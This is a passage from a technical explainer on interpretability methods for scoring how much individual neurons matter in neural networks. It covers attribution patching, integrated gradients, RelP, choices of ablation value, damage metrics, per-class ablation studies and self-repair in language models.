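But this wastes computation if you do it for one neuron at a time. It takes ten forward and ten backward passes to approximate an effect that you could measure exactly by removing the neuron and running one forward pass. Integrated gradients saves computation only when you shrink many neurons together, because each backward pass then gives the slopes for all of them.

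Shrinking neurons together also changes what the score means. If both neurons in the example shrink to zero together, the logit falls from 8 to 0 and the loss rises by 0.693. Each neuron's score is half of that, 0.346, which is 19 times the increase in loss from removing either one alone. The scores add up to the effect of removing all the neurons, a property called completeness, but they no longer estimate the effect of removing one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the total depends only on the start and end points, while each neuron's share depends on the path between them.

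Conductance takes its path from the input. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, start from an uninformative input, such as a black image, and turn it gradually into the real one. The neurons take whatever activations the network gives them along the way. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that one can then compute a neuron's conductance as a simple sum over the steps:

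conductance = s₁ × (h₁ − h₀) + s₂ × (h₂ − h₁) + …

Here hᵢ is the neuron's activation at step i, and sᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to that activation. Suppose the output equals a neuron's activation up to a ceiling of 1, and the activation rises from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the conductance is 1, which is correct. The first-order estimate is 0 because the output is flat at the end. The first-order estimate can also be too high. If the output is the amount by which the activation exceeds 1, and the activation is 1.1, the estimate is 1.1, while the output and the conductance are both 0.1.

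On a real image classifier, though, conductance predicted the effect of removing single filters less well than activation times slope did. Dhamdhere and colleagues scored filters on 100 images, removed them one by one, and found a correlation with the measured effect of 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for activation times slope. They argue that removing one filter at a time artificially favours activation times slope. That is fair if the goal is to divide up the whole output, but for predicting single removals, activation times slope is the better choice here and takes less compute.

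They limited the test to 100 images because their way of computing conductance "didn't scale very well". The sum above fixed that but was still slow. When Shrikumar and colleagues tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits, computing the sum with ten steps took 564 seconds, partly because of inefficient code. Multiplying the slope by the change in activation took 14 seconds. When they set a tenth of a layer's neurons to their values for a black image, both methods predicted the effect about equally badly. They warn against expecting the two methods to perform equally elsewhere, because the slope at one point is vulnerable to saturation.

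### Attribution patching

In language models, researchers often replace a neuron's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt instead of zero. "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". Giving the neuron its activation from the second prompt while the model reads the first is called activation patching, and it takes a forward pass per neuron like any other removal. Attribution patching is the first-order estimate of the result:

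change in loss ≈ (h₀ − h) × g

The only change is that h₀ comes from the contrasting prompt, which requires a second forward pass. Scoring all the neurons for a pair of prompts therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

The same estimate works for connections. The small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections between its attention heads and MLP blocks, already a lot to test one by one. Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in the sender's output by the slope at the receiver's input. Like every first-order estimate, it fails where that slope is near zero.

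Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore combined edge attribution patching with integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG. It shifts the vectors entering the first layer from the contrasting prompt's values to the real prompt's in five steps and averages the slopes. Li and Subramani, discussed below, apply the same method to neurons. In theory, EAP-IG takes five times as much computation as edge attribution patching. Blending the activations inside the network instead requires separate passes for each layer, so ten steps in a 32-layer model would take 320 backward passes per prompt.

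EAP-IG differs from conductance only in that it multiplies the average slope by the neuron's whole change in activation, whereas conductance multiplies the slope at each step by the change in that step. The two agree if the activation changes at a steady rate, but it usually doesn't, so EAP-IG scores need not add up to the total effect. EAP-IG also works when the damage is measured by the divergence from the original network's output, for which the plain first-order estimate is always zero. It works because it uses the slopes at the blended inputs, which are not always zero.

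### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, gets by with a single backward pass and changes the rules of that pass instead. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took the rules from LRP, the method that divides the output among the neurons layer by layer. The forward pass stays as it is. In the backward pass, RelP treats some of the quantities from the forward pass as constants, so that the network behaves like a linear one. Arora and colleagues apply it to Llama's neurons with these rules:

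- Normalisation divides a vector by its size. RelP freezes the size.
- An attention head adds up information from other tokens, weighted by how much attention it pays to each. RelP freezes those attention weights.
- Llama's activation curve, SiLU, multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. RelP freezes σ(x).
- Where the network multiplies two computed numbers, RelP halves the slope for each. If 2 × 5 gives 10, ordinary slopes credit both numbers with the full 10, and halving them restores the correct total.

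For the SiLU curve, freezing can estimate the effect of removal better than the true slope does. SiLU reaches its lowest point, −0.28, at x = −1.28. The true slope there is zero, so an ordinary backward pass gives no credit to anything that contributed to x. The frozen factor is 0.22, and 0.22 × −1.28 is −0.28, which equals the difference between SiLU at x and SiLU at zero. RelP in effect replaces the tangent with a straight line from the origin to the actual point. This line gives the exact effect of removing all of x, but only approximates the effect of removing one of many contributions to it.

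Freezing these parts also leaves out real effects. Suppose a neuron marks a name so that an attention head in a later layer attends to it. Removing the neuron shifts the head's attention elsewhere, but RelP holds the attention fixed, so the neuron's score doesn't include this effect. A neuron can also make the running vector longer, so that normalisation shrinks everything else in it, and RelP leaves this out too.

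Despite this, RelP's estimates have matched the effects of real interventions well. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs of sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. Whole blocks are harder to estimate linearly than single neurons, so RelP's advantage is probably smaller for neurons. Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients on Llama's neurons and found that RelP did better in almost every setting, though it needed only one backward pass instead of ten.

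Methods that need few passes through the network have made it practical to score neurons on a large scale, but different methods identify different neurons as important. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran EAP-IG and RelP on five models with 229,376 to 350,208 neurons each, using 1,000 examples for each of six tasks. Of the neurons that at least one method selected for a task, both selected only 16% on average. For attention heads and MLP blocks, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.36. The choice of method can therefore change an explanation a great deal, so saving passes is a poor reason to choose one.

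### Neurons that a cheap estimate misses

Removing a neuron exposes an estimate that is too high, but a neuron whose estimate is too low may never be removed and checked. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for important parts of a network that attribution patching ranks low, and found two common causes of these underestimates.

One source of error is saturation, especially in attention. An attention head compares scores for different tokens and turns them into weights that add up to 1. If one token's score is 8 higher than another's, it gets 99.97% of their combined weight. A change that made the scores equal would split that weight evenly, but the slope predicts a shift of only about 0.3 percentage points. Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the slope only for the rest of the network. For all the heads together, this takes less computation than two forward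 passes. A neuron's own activation function doesn't cause this error, because the estimate starts from the neuron's output, but saturation in later layers still can.

The other cause is cancellation. A neuron may affect the output directly and also through later layers, in opposite directions, so a small error in estimating one effect can produce a large relative error in the total. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. An estimate of −0.99 for the indirect effect is only 10% too large, but it gives a total of 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

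To reduce the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the slopes that run through that layer. They then average the absolute values of the estimates, with a small correction for the pass that blocks the neuron's own layer. In the example, if the indirect effect runs through one layer of a 32-layer model, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00. The average is 0.042, which is still too low but four times the original estimate. In Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion weights, this method found a neuron that the original estimate had missed, whose direct effect was about 12 times its total effect.

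Together with the attention repair, this makes up the method AtP\*. The extra backward passes are not always worth running, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt, and averaging over many prompts reduces the problem. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts and plain attribution patching for scoring neurons over many pairs.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the errors mainly to how the rest of the network responds. The curvature of a neuron's own activation curve was almost unrelated to the curvature of the network's output. Using the neuron's curvature to correct the scores produced errors of more than 750%, worse than making no correction. Examining a neuron by itself therefore won't show whether its score is reliable.

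### Screening and confirmation

The usual compromise is to score everything with a cheap estimate and then remove the highest-scoring neurons one at a time to measure their real effects. These are the costs for 1,000 prompts on Llama's 458,752 neurons, with a contrasting prompt for each where the method uses one:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every neuron | 459 million | 0 |
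| First-order estimate of removal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attribution patching or RelP | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Attribution patching with each layer blocked in turn | 2,000 | 33,000 |
| Attribution patching, then patching the top 1,000 neurons | 1,002,000 | 1,000 |

Confirming the top 1,000 neurons takes far more computation than the screening, but still only about 0.2% of the full count. Because confirmation takes up so much of the total, a screening method that uses somewhat more computation is worthwhile if it produces a better shortlist.

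The shortlist should be longer than the final list. Zhang and Wang found an attention head in GPT-2 that had the seventh-largest real effect but that attribution patching ranked 27th, so a shortlist of fewer than 27 would have missed it. To check what a shortlist has missed, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining neurons. For each neuron, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect still undetected. The method assumes that the effects of different neurons roughly add up, which is doubtful when some neurons compensate for the removal of others.

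Zhang and Wang propose correcting doubtful estimates instead of measuring them. They calculate each head's second-order term from the whole network's curvature and flag the heads where it is large compared with the first-order estimate. On Llama 3.1, adding this term reduced the error for the five most important heads from 20% to 8% when the model had to name a recipient, but only from 53% to 51% when it had to recall a fact.

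This much computation is hard to justify, because the term needs at least one separate backward pass for each head, while patching the head takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. The computation for their comparison with integrated gradients is even harder to justify, because they ran that method separately for each head, which would have taken about 25 days of processor time per task.

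In later work with Zheng, they went back to exact measurements and used them to improve the remaining estimates. On a single prompt, the errors of attribution patching tend to have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues therefore patch a small sample of neurons from across the ranking, take the median error, and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. They use the remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer, this reduced the average error by 11% to 26% in models of 9 to 32 billion weights, compared with using the same time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. Because the correction is the same for every unchecked neuron, it improves the sizes of their scores but doesn't change their order.

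The number of neurons that must be checked depends heavily on the task and the question being asked. The 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model has 14,336 neurons per layer. To reduce the total error to 1% of the total effect by patching alone, Zhang and colleagues needed 32 checks per layer for verb agreement, 2,416 for naming a recipient and 5,664 for recalling a fact. Finding the ten most important neurons in a layer was much easier, and both ways of allocating about 256 checks found nearly all of them. Those checks took 1.3 to 2.1 seconds per layer. At that rate, checking all 42 layers would take about 1 to 1.5 minutes for one decision and 15 to 24 hours for 1,000 prompts.

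## What replaces the removed neuron and how the damage is measured

Removing the shortlisted neurons one at a time gives each an exact score, but only for the chosen method of removal. Later layers compute with the neuron's activation, so another number has to replace it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value that means "nothing here". Many researchers use zero, but zero is an activation like any other and can itself change the answer.

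Consider again a neuron that only supplies a constant, say 5 on every input. The logit of "yes" is the sum of this 5, a bias of −5, and the evidence from the rest of the network, which is 2 when "yes" is right and −2 when "no" is right. The network gives the right answer a probability of 88% every time, and its loss is 0.127. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the logit to −3 or −7, so the network always answers "no" and its average loss rises to 1.525. Setting the neuron to its mean, which is 5, changes nothing. The neuron's importance is therefore 1.4 with zero replacement and 0 with mean replacement.

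*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains that zero replacement removes both a component's average output and its variation from input to input, while mean replacement removes only the variation. A network can need a neuron that always outputs 5, just as it needs its biases, but a constant output can't explain why the network answered "yes" to one input and "no" to another. Mean replacement therefore gives a more useful score for explaining such differences.

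### Choosing the replacement value

The mean can also be a bad choice. For example, a neuron that detects dogs might have an activation of 10 on the 10% of images that contain a dog and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 1, a value it never takes. If a later neuron signals a dog whenever this activation is above 0.5, replacing the activation with its mean makes the network detect a dog in every image without one, while replacing it with zero only makes the network miss the real dogs.

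This may be why mean replacement did more damage than zero replacement in an image classifier in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018). *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) found the opposite in a few of its networks, though the difference was slight.

Resampling replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another input, drawn at random. The replacement is always a value the neuron actually takes, but it can carry false information about the current input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this "spoofing" and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information the neuron carried.

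Suppose a network has only two possible inputs, equally common, and relies on one neuron to tell them apart, giving the right answer a probability of 99%. Without the neuron's information, the best it could do is give each answer 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If the neuron instead takes the activation it has on the other input, the network gives the right answer 1%, for a loss of 4.6. Resampling picks the other input half the time, so the average loss is 2.3, more than three times the loss from the missing information alone.

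A contrasting input, such as "The key on the cabinet" for "The keys on the cabinet", reduces this problem because the two prompts are otherwise the same, so the score covers only what differs between them. A neuron that detects English text has the same activation on both prompts and scores zero, even if the model's output depends on it in both cases. Li and Janson add that someone has to design the contrasts for each task, which may be impossible for more general behaviour.

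Their own proposal, optimal ablation, uses one constant for the whole dataset and chooses the one that does the least damage:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average divergence between the outputs with h = a and the original outputs

The constant that does the least damage on average is found by gradient descent, usually starting from the neuron's mean value. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. Resampling, for example, does the average damage of many constants, which can't be lower than the damage done by the best one. If everything after the neuron is linear and damage is measured by squared distance, the best constant is the mean, so mean replacement is reasonable where the later layers are roughly linear.

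Li and Janson compared these replacements on the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". In the contrasting inputs, the people had different names.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with scores from contrasting inputs | Optimal score as a share of this score (median) |
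|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Contrasting input | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did about a ninth of the damage that replacing it with zero did. Neither zero nor the best constant carries information about the input, so the other eight ninths came from the choice of zero, not from the missing information. The difference might be smaller for single neurons, since each contributes much less than a head or a block.

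Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. It also can't explain a single decision using only the input that produced it. With one input in the dataset, the best constant is the neuron's actual activation, so every neuron scores zero. Mean ablation has the same problem. The constant therefore has to come from a wider dataset, which determines what the decision is compared with. For example, the mean over all photographs gives a different comparison from the mean over photographs of animals.

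Zero and mean replacement remain common, partly because they are simple. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) tried both on the neurons of reward models, which score other models' answers, and used zero because mean replacement gave more variable results. Steadier results are not necessarily more accurate, however. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tested how it recalls facts. The first layer's MLP block ranked as most important with zero replacement, mean replacement and activations swapped between inputs, but the sizes of the effects depended on the replacement used.

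The choice of replacement value matters more when a study replaces more of the network. In *Through the Looking Glass*, zero, mean and resampled values gave results within seven percentage points of each other when the study removed a small set of components. When it kept this set and replaced everything else, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zero, 5% with the mean and 3% with resampled values.

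Replacing a single weight with zero has nearly the same effect as replacing it with the mean of its matrix, because that mean is usually close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced most of the weights in selected matrices of Gemma 3 1B, a language model with about 1 billion weights. Using the matrix's mean instead of zero typically changed the measured effect on the output by about 2%.

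### Activations that never occur in training

A common objection to all these scores is that removal puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. The network may then fail because the state is unusual, even if the removed part carried no useful information.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) how large this effect can be when pixels are removed. Their classifier chose among 1,000 classes and labelled 76.68% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. When they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels blanked out reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information, and the original classifier had failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

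Neurons have the same problem, because their activations depend on each other. Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted as a point, always fall within a circle of radius 1. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first neuron's value from the first input with the second neuron's value from the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such swaps eventually leave the natural range unless its shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Replacing a neuron's activation with one from a real input can therefore still produce an unrealistic state.

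An unrealistic state can activate parts of the network that are inactive on real inputs. Suppose two neurons always have equal activations, and a later neuron outputs the amount by which the second exceeds the first. The later neuron outputs zero on every real input. If you set the first neuron to zero while the second is at 3, the later neuron outputs 3, and any effect this has on the answer counts towards the first neuron's importance. Grant and colleagues call this a "hidden pathway". They built a small network in which an intervention produces exactly the answer a researcher would expect. On some inputs, however, it does so only through a neuron that is inactive on all real inputs, so the experiment would seem to confirm a false explanation.

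An unrealistic state does no harm if its difference from a natural one doesn't affect the later layers. Li and Janson argue that one can usually work out a neuron's activation almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that never occurs naturally. That is a problem only if the replacement misleads the later layers. A natural state can mislead them too, as in the network with two inputs, where the activation from the other input gave a loss of 4.6.

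### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned their retraining experiment into a test for explanation methods, called ROAR (remove and retrain). It has four steps:

1. Use the method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, and do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered dataset, five times over.
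4. Measure how far the accuracy falls, and compare this with removing pixels at random.

A good method should find the pixels whose removal most lowers the accuracy of a network retrained without them. Hooker and colleagues first tried the test on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 and started on the informative ones.

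The basic methods tested on photographs, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random. Some methods that combine estimates from several noisy copies of an image did much better.

But ROAR measures whether a new network can recover the removed information from what is left, not how important that information was to the original network. Suppose two pixels always have the same colour and the original network uses only the left one. Removing the left pixel from all the images doesn't lower a retrained network's accuracy, because it can learn to use the right one. The left pixel therefore seems unimportant, although the original network's decisions depended on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different one and that accuracy may not drop until all the redundant features are gone. A large drop after retraining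 is good evidence that the removed pixels were informative, but the absence of a drop is little evidence of how the original network made its decisions.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry importance maps.

Researchers can also retrain a network after removing internal parts. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) sets a classifier's largest weights to zero and trains the others further. Momentum from earlier training steps can move a removed weight even when its current gradient is zero, so the study resets these weights to zero after every step. The accuracy after retraining shows how well the remaining weights can learn to classify images without the largest ones.

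Another solution is to train the network with dropout, a common technique that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero at each step. The network then learns to treat zero as a sign that a neuron is missing. Li and Janson agree that replacing a neuron with zero would then accurately measure the effect of deleting it. They object that dropout also trains the network to spread the same information over many neurons, which makes the network harder to explain.

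*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the tokens of a prompt. Its 8-billion-weight model, Steerling-8B, is trained on text in which a special mask hides some of the tokens, so masking a token later to test its importance gives the model a kind of input it saw in training. This training does not prepare the model for the removal of neurons.

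### Loss, accuracy and logit difference

The score also depends on how you measure the damage. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the logit difference between the right answer and its only rival. The table shows what happens on three inputs when you remove the neuron.

| Logit difference | Probability of the right answer | Rise in loss | The network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → 4 | 99.8% → 98.2% | 0.016 | stays right |
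| 1 → −1 | 73% → 27% | 1.00 | becomes wrong |
| −4 → −6 | 1.8% → 0.2% | 1.98 | stays wrong |

Measured by logit difference, the neuron is equally important for all three inputs. By loss, it is more than 100 times as important where the network was badly wrong as where it was confidently right. By accuracy, it matters only where the network was unsure. Averaging the loss over many inputs will therefore give high scores to neurons that affect the network's mistakes, even if other neurons do more to produce its correct answers.

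Probability has a similar weakness. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. Measuring probability can also miss neurons that count against an answer, because a probability already near zero can't fall much further.

The choice of corruption method and metric affects conclusions about real models. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) looked for the MLP blocks and tokens that GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, uses to recall facts. Earlier work had drawn attention to the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower". The study calculated a ratio for how much this token stands out. With one way of corrupting the prompt, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. With another,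 it was 1.74 and 0.77.

Accuracy is easy to understand but misses damage that doesn't change the model's answer. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a language model had to choose between two names, and the average logit difference was about 3.5, which makes the right name 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Removing a component that contributes 3 of the 3.5 would destroy most of this preference but leave the answer the same, so the component's measured effect on accuracy would be zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* therefore recommends continuous measures for finding important components. It accepts accuracy for confirming a result, since researchers often want to know whether the model gets the answer right.

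Logit difference is usually the best choice for explaining one decision, but it requires a specific alternative to compare against. In the sentence about Mary and John, a neuron that registers that a name should come next may raise the logits of both names equally. It then scores zero, even though the model might have said "him" without it. Detecting this neuron would require comparing "John" with "him" instead of "Mary".

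One must also decide whether to compare the damaged network's outputs with the correct answers or with the original network's outputs. If a neuron turns ten wrong answers into right ones and ten right answers into wrong ones, removing it leaves accuracy unchanged. Its importance for accuracy is therefore zero, but a comparison with the original outputs counts all 20 changed answers.

Li and Janson prefer this comparison for explanation because an account of what a network does should include its mistakes. But like the squared scores used for pruning, it has no sign, so it can't distinguish the neurons that caused a mistake from those that prevented it.

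### From a whole dataset to a single class

Averaging over a dataset can hide large effects on part of it. If a classifier has 365 classes of equal size and removing a neuron lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points in one class, overall accuracy falls by only 0.14 points. This problem was central to a 2018 debate about whether the neurons that respond to a particular class are the important ones.

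Morcos and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, measured each neuron's selectivity:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here m is the neuron's average activation on the class it responds to most, and r is its average on all the other classes. A neuron that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They tested a small network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They set each neuron or filter to zero and measured the effect on the test images.

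A neuron's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing the more selective filters did less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective filters were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective neurons might harm a network, and that studying them to understand the network may mislead researchers.

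Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured accuracy for each class separately. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a filter that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. If those two drops are in percentage points, they account for about half of the overall drop. Removing a filter that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50%.

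When Zhou and colleagues removed single filters from the last convolutional layer, more than half of the removals lowered accuracy on some class by over 10%. A filter's selectivity predicted the damage well when they measured the damage in the worst-affected class. Like Morcos and colleagues, they also found that more selective filters mattered less for overall accuracy. The two findings are compatible because they use different measures of damage.

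Picking the worst of 365 classes for each filter will turn up some large drops in accuracy by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues mixed a layer's filters by a random rotation, removed one of the resulting mixtures, and rotated back. They picked the worst class for each mixture in the same way, but the drops were smaller than for real filters. The concentration of damage in particular classes is therefore a real property of the filters.

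They also found that applying dropout to a layer greatly reduced the largest drop in any one class from removing one of that layer's filters. This fits Li and Janson's later warning that dropout spreads information over many neurons.

Amjad and colleagues found another reason why selective neurons can look unimportant. They trained fully connected networks, which have neurons instead of filters, on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. They calculated how informative each neuron's activation was about the class, then removed neurons in groups, starting with the least or the most informative. They repeated this for 35 to 50 networks of each type.

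When they ranked all the neurons of a digit network together, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing neurons at random. This agrees with Morcos and colleagues. But when they ranked the neurons within each layer, the more informative neurons were usually the more important ones. An invented example with four neurons shows how both can be true:

| Neuron | Layer | Information about the class | Damage when removed |
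|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |

Within each layer, removing the more informative neuron does more damage, but across both layers, the two most informative neurons do the least damage when removed. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group reverses in the combined groups.

Amjad and colleagues explain the pattern by what the layers do. Neurons in the first layer detect general features that individually reveal little about the class, but all later layers depend on those features. Neurons in the second layer reveal more about the class, but many of them are redundant.

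This only partly reconciles the results. Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately and still found no relationship in the later ones. Their image networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues report that the relationship within layers is weak in networks with batch normalisation or S-shaped activation curves. Whether selective neurons matter may therefore depend on how the network was built as well as how it is analysed.

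Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used the scores to explain which features a classifier uses to recognize each kind of scene. They scored the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a network that classifies the same 365 kinds of place, setting each filter to zero without retraining. They measured how well the network could distinguish one kind of scene from all the others on a balanced set of images, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. They ranked the filters on training images and tested the ranking on new ones, to avoid picking filters that seemed important only by chance.

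For ski resorts, the four most important filters responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees:

| Filters removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All but the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty filters, about 4% of the layer, were both necessary for recognising ski resorts and nearly sufficient. Results for the other classes were similar. Removing the 20 most important filters for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by only 3.6%.

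Removing the filters must also hurt other classes, perhaps other scenes with snow or mountains, because overall accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points. With classes of equal size, getting every ski resort wrong would lower it by at most 0.27 points. Bau and colleagues also found that the filters which best matched a recognisable concept were those that mattered to many classes.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found a similar mixture, with some neurons mattering for most classes, some for particular classes, and some not at all. Researchers often ask the same question about language models, but for tasks or objectives instead of classes. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, for example, separately removes neurons that matter only for judging whether an answer is helpful, only for judging whether it is harmless, and for both.

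Even the average for one class or task can hide a neuron's effect on a single decision. If a neuron raises the logit of "ski resort" by 2 on half the photographs of ski resorts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average effect on the logit is zero, though it may have determined the answer for many of the photographs.

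## Neurons that back each other up

The score from removing a single neuron correctly measures that neuron's effect, but only while all the other neurons still work. In the earlier example, two neurons each add 4 to a logit of 8, and removing either one raises the loss by 0.0178. Removing both lowers the logit to 0, which makes the two answers equally likely, and raises the loss by 0.693. That is about 19 times the sum of the two separate effects, 0.036.

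The scores of single neurons can also add up to more than the effect of removing those neurons together. The table shows three ways two neurons, A and B, can combine. In each case, performance is 1 with both neurons and 0 with neither.

| How A and B combine | Performance with only one | Score of A | Score of B | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
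| Both are needed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If either neuron alone is enough to produce the answer, both score zero, as if neither contributed to it. If both are needed, each is credited with the whole effect, and the scores add up to twice the total. The interaction between two neurons is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. It is 1 when either neuron is enough, −1 when both are needed, and 0 when they contribute independently.

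Deleting every neuron with a score of zero would remove both backups and ruin the network. Mozer and Smolensky's procedure avoids this by deleting one neuron at a time and rescoring the rest, so B's score rises to 1 once A is deleted.

Removing neurons in pairs can reveal backups, but the 8-billion-weight Llama model has 105 billion pairs. At 10 milliseconds per forward pass, testing them all on one prompt would take 33 years. Testing pairs would also miss any group of three neurons in which any one is enough to do the job, because the third still does it when the other two are removed.

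Interactions can be confusing even in a tiny network. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied one that played the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. Removing one of its neurons, with all 11 of its connections, made little difference. But cutting just one of those connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network. The network played worse with the neuron missing its loop than with the whole neuron removed. Fakhar and Hilgetag also found a few pairs of parts in which removing the second restored the performance lost by removing the first. Neuroscientists have seen the same effect in brains, where a second injury sometimes reverses the effects of an earlier one.

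### Self-repair in language models

When you remove part of a language model, the later layers receive different inputs and so produce different outputs. These changes sometimes make up for part of the damage, which researchers call self-repair. The remaining weights stay the same, whereas Optimal Brain Surgeon adjusts them to compensate for a removal.

Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a part's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the part's own output adds to the logit of the answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect, which is the usual removal score, is how far the logit falls when they remove the part and let the later layers respond. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest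 of the model has repaired 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, even though a removal can also disrupt later layers. They tested a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For middle layers, the rest of the model restored about 70% of the lost logit. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less.

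Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes self-repair, since it trains a network to work when neurons are missing. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, which ruled dropout out as a general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was partial on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

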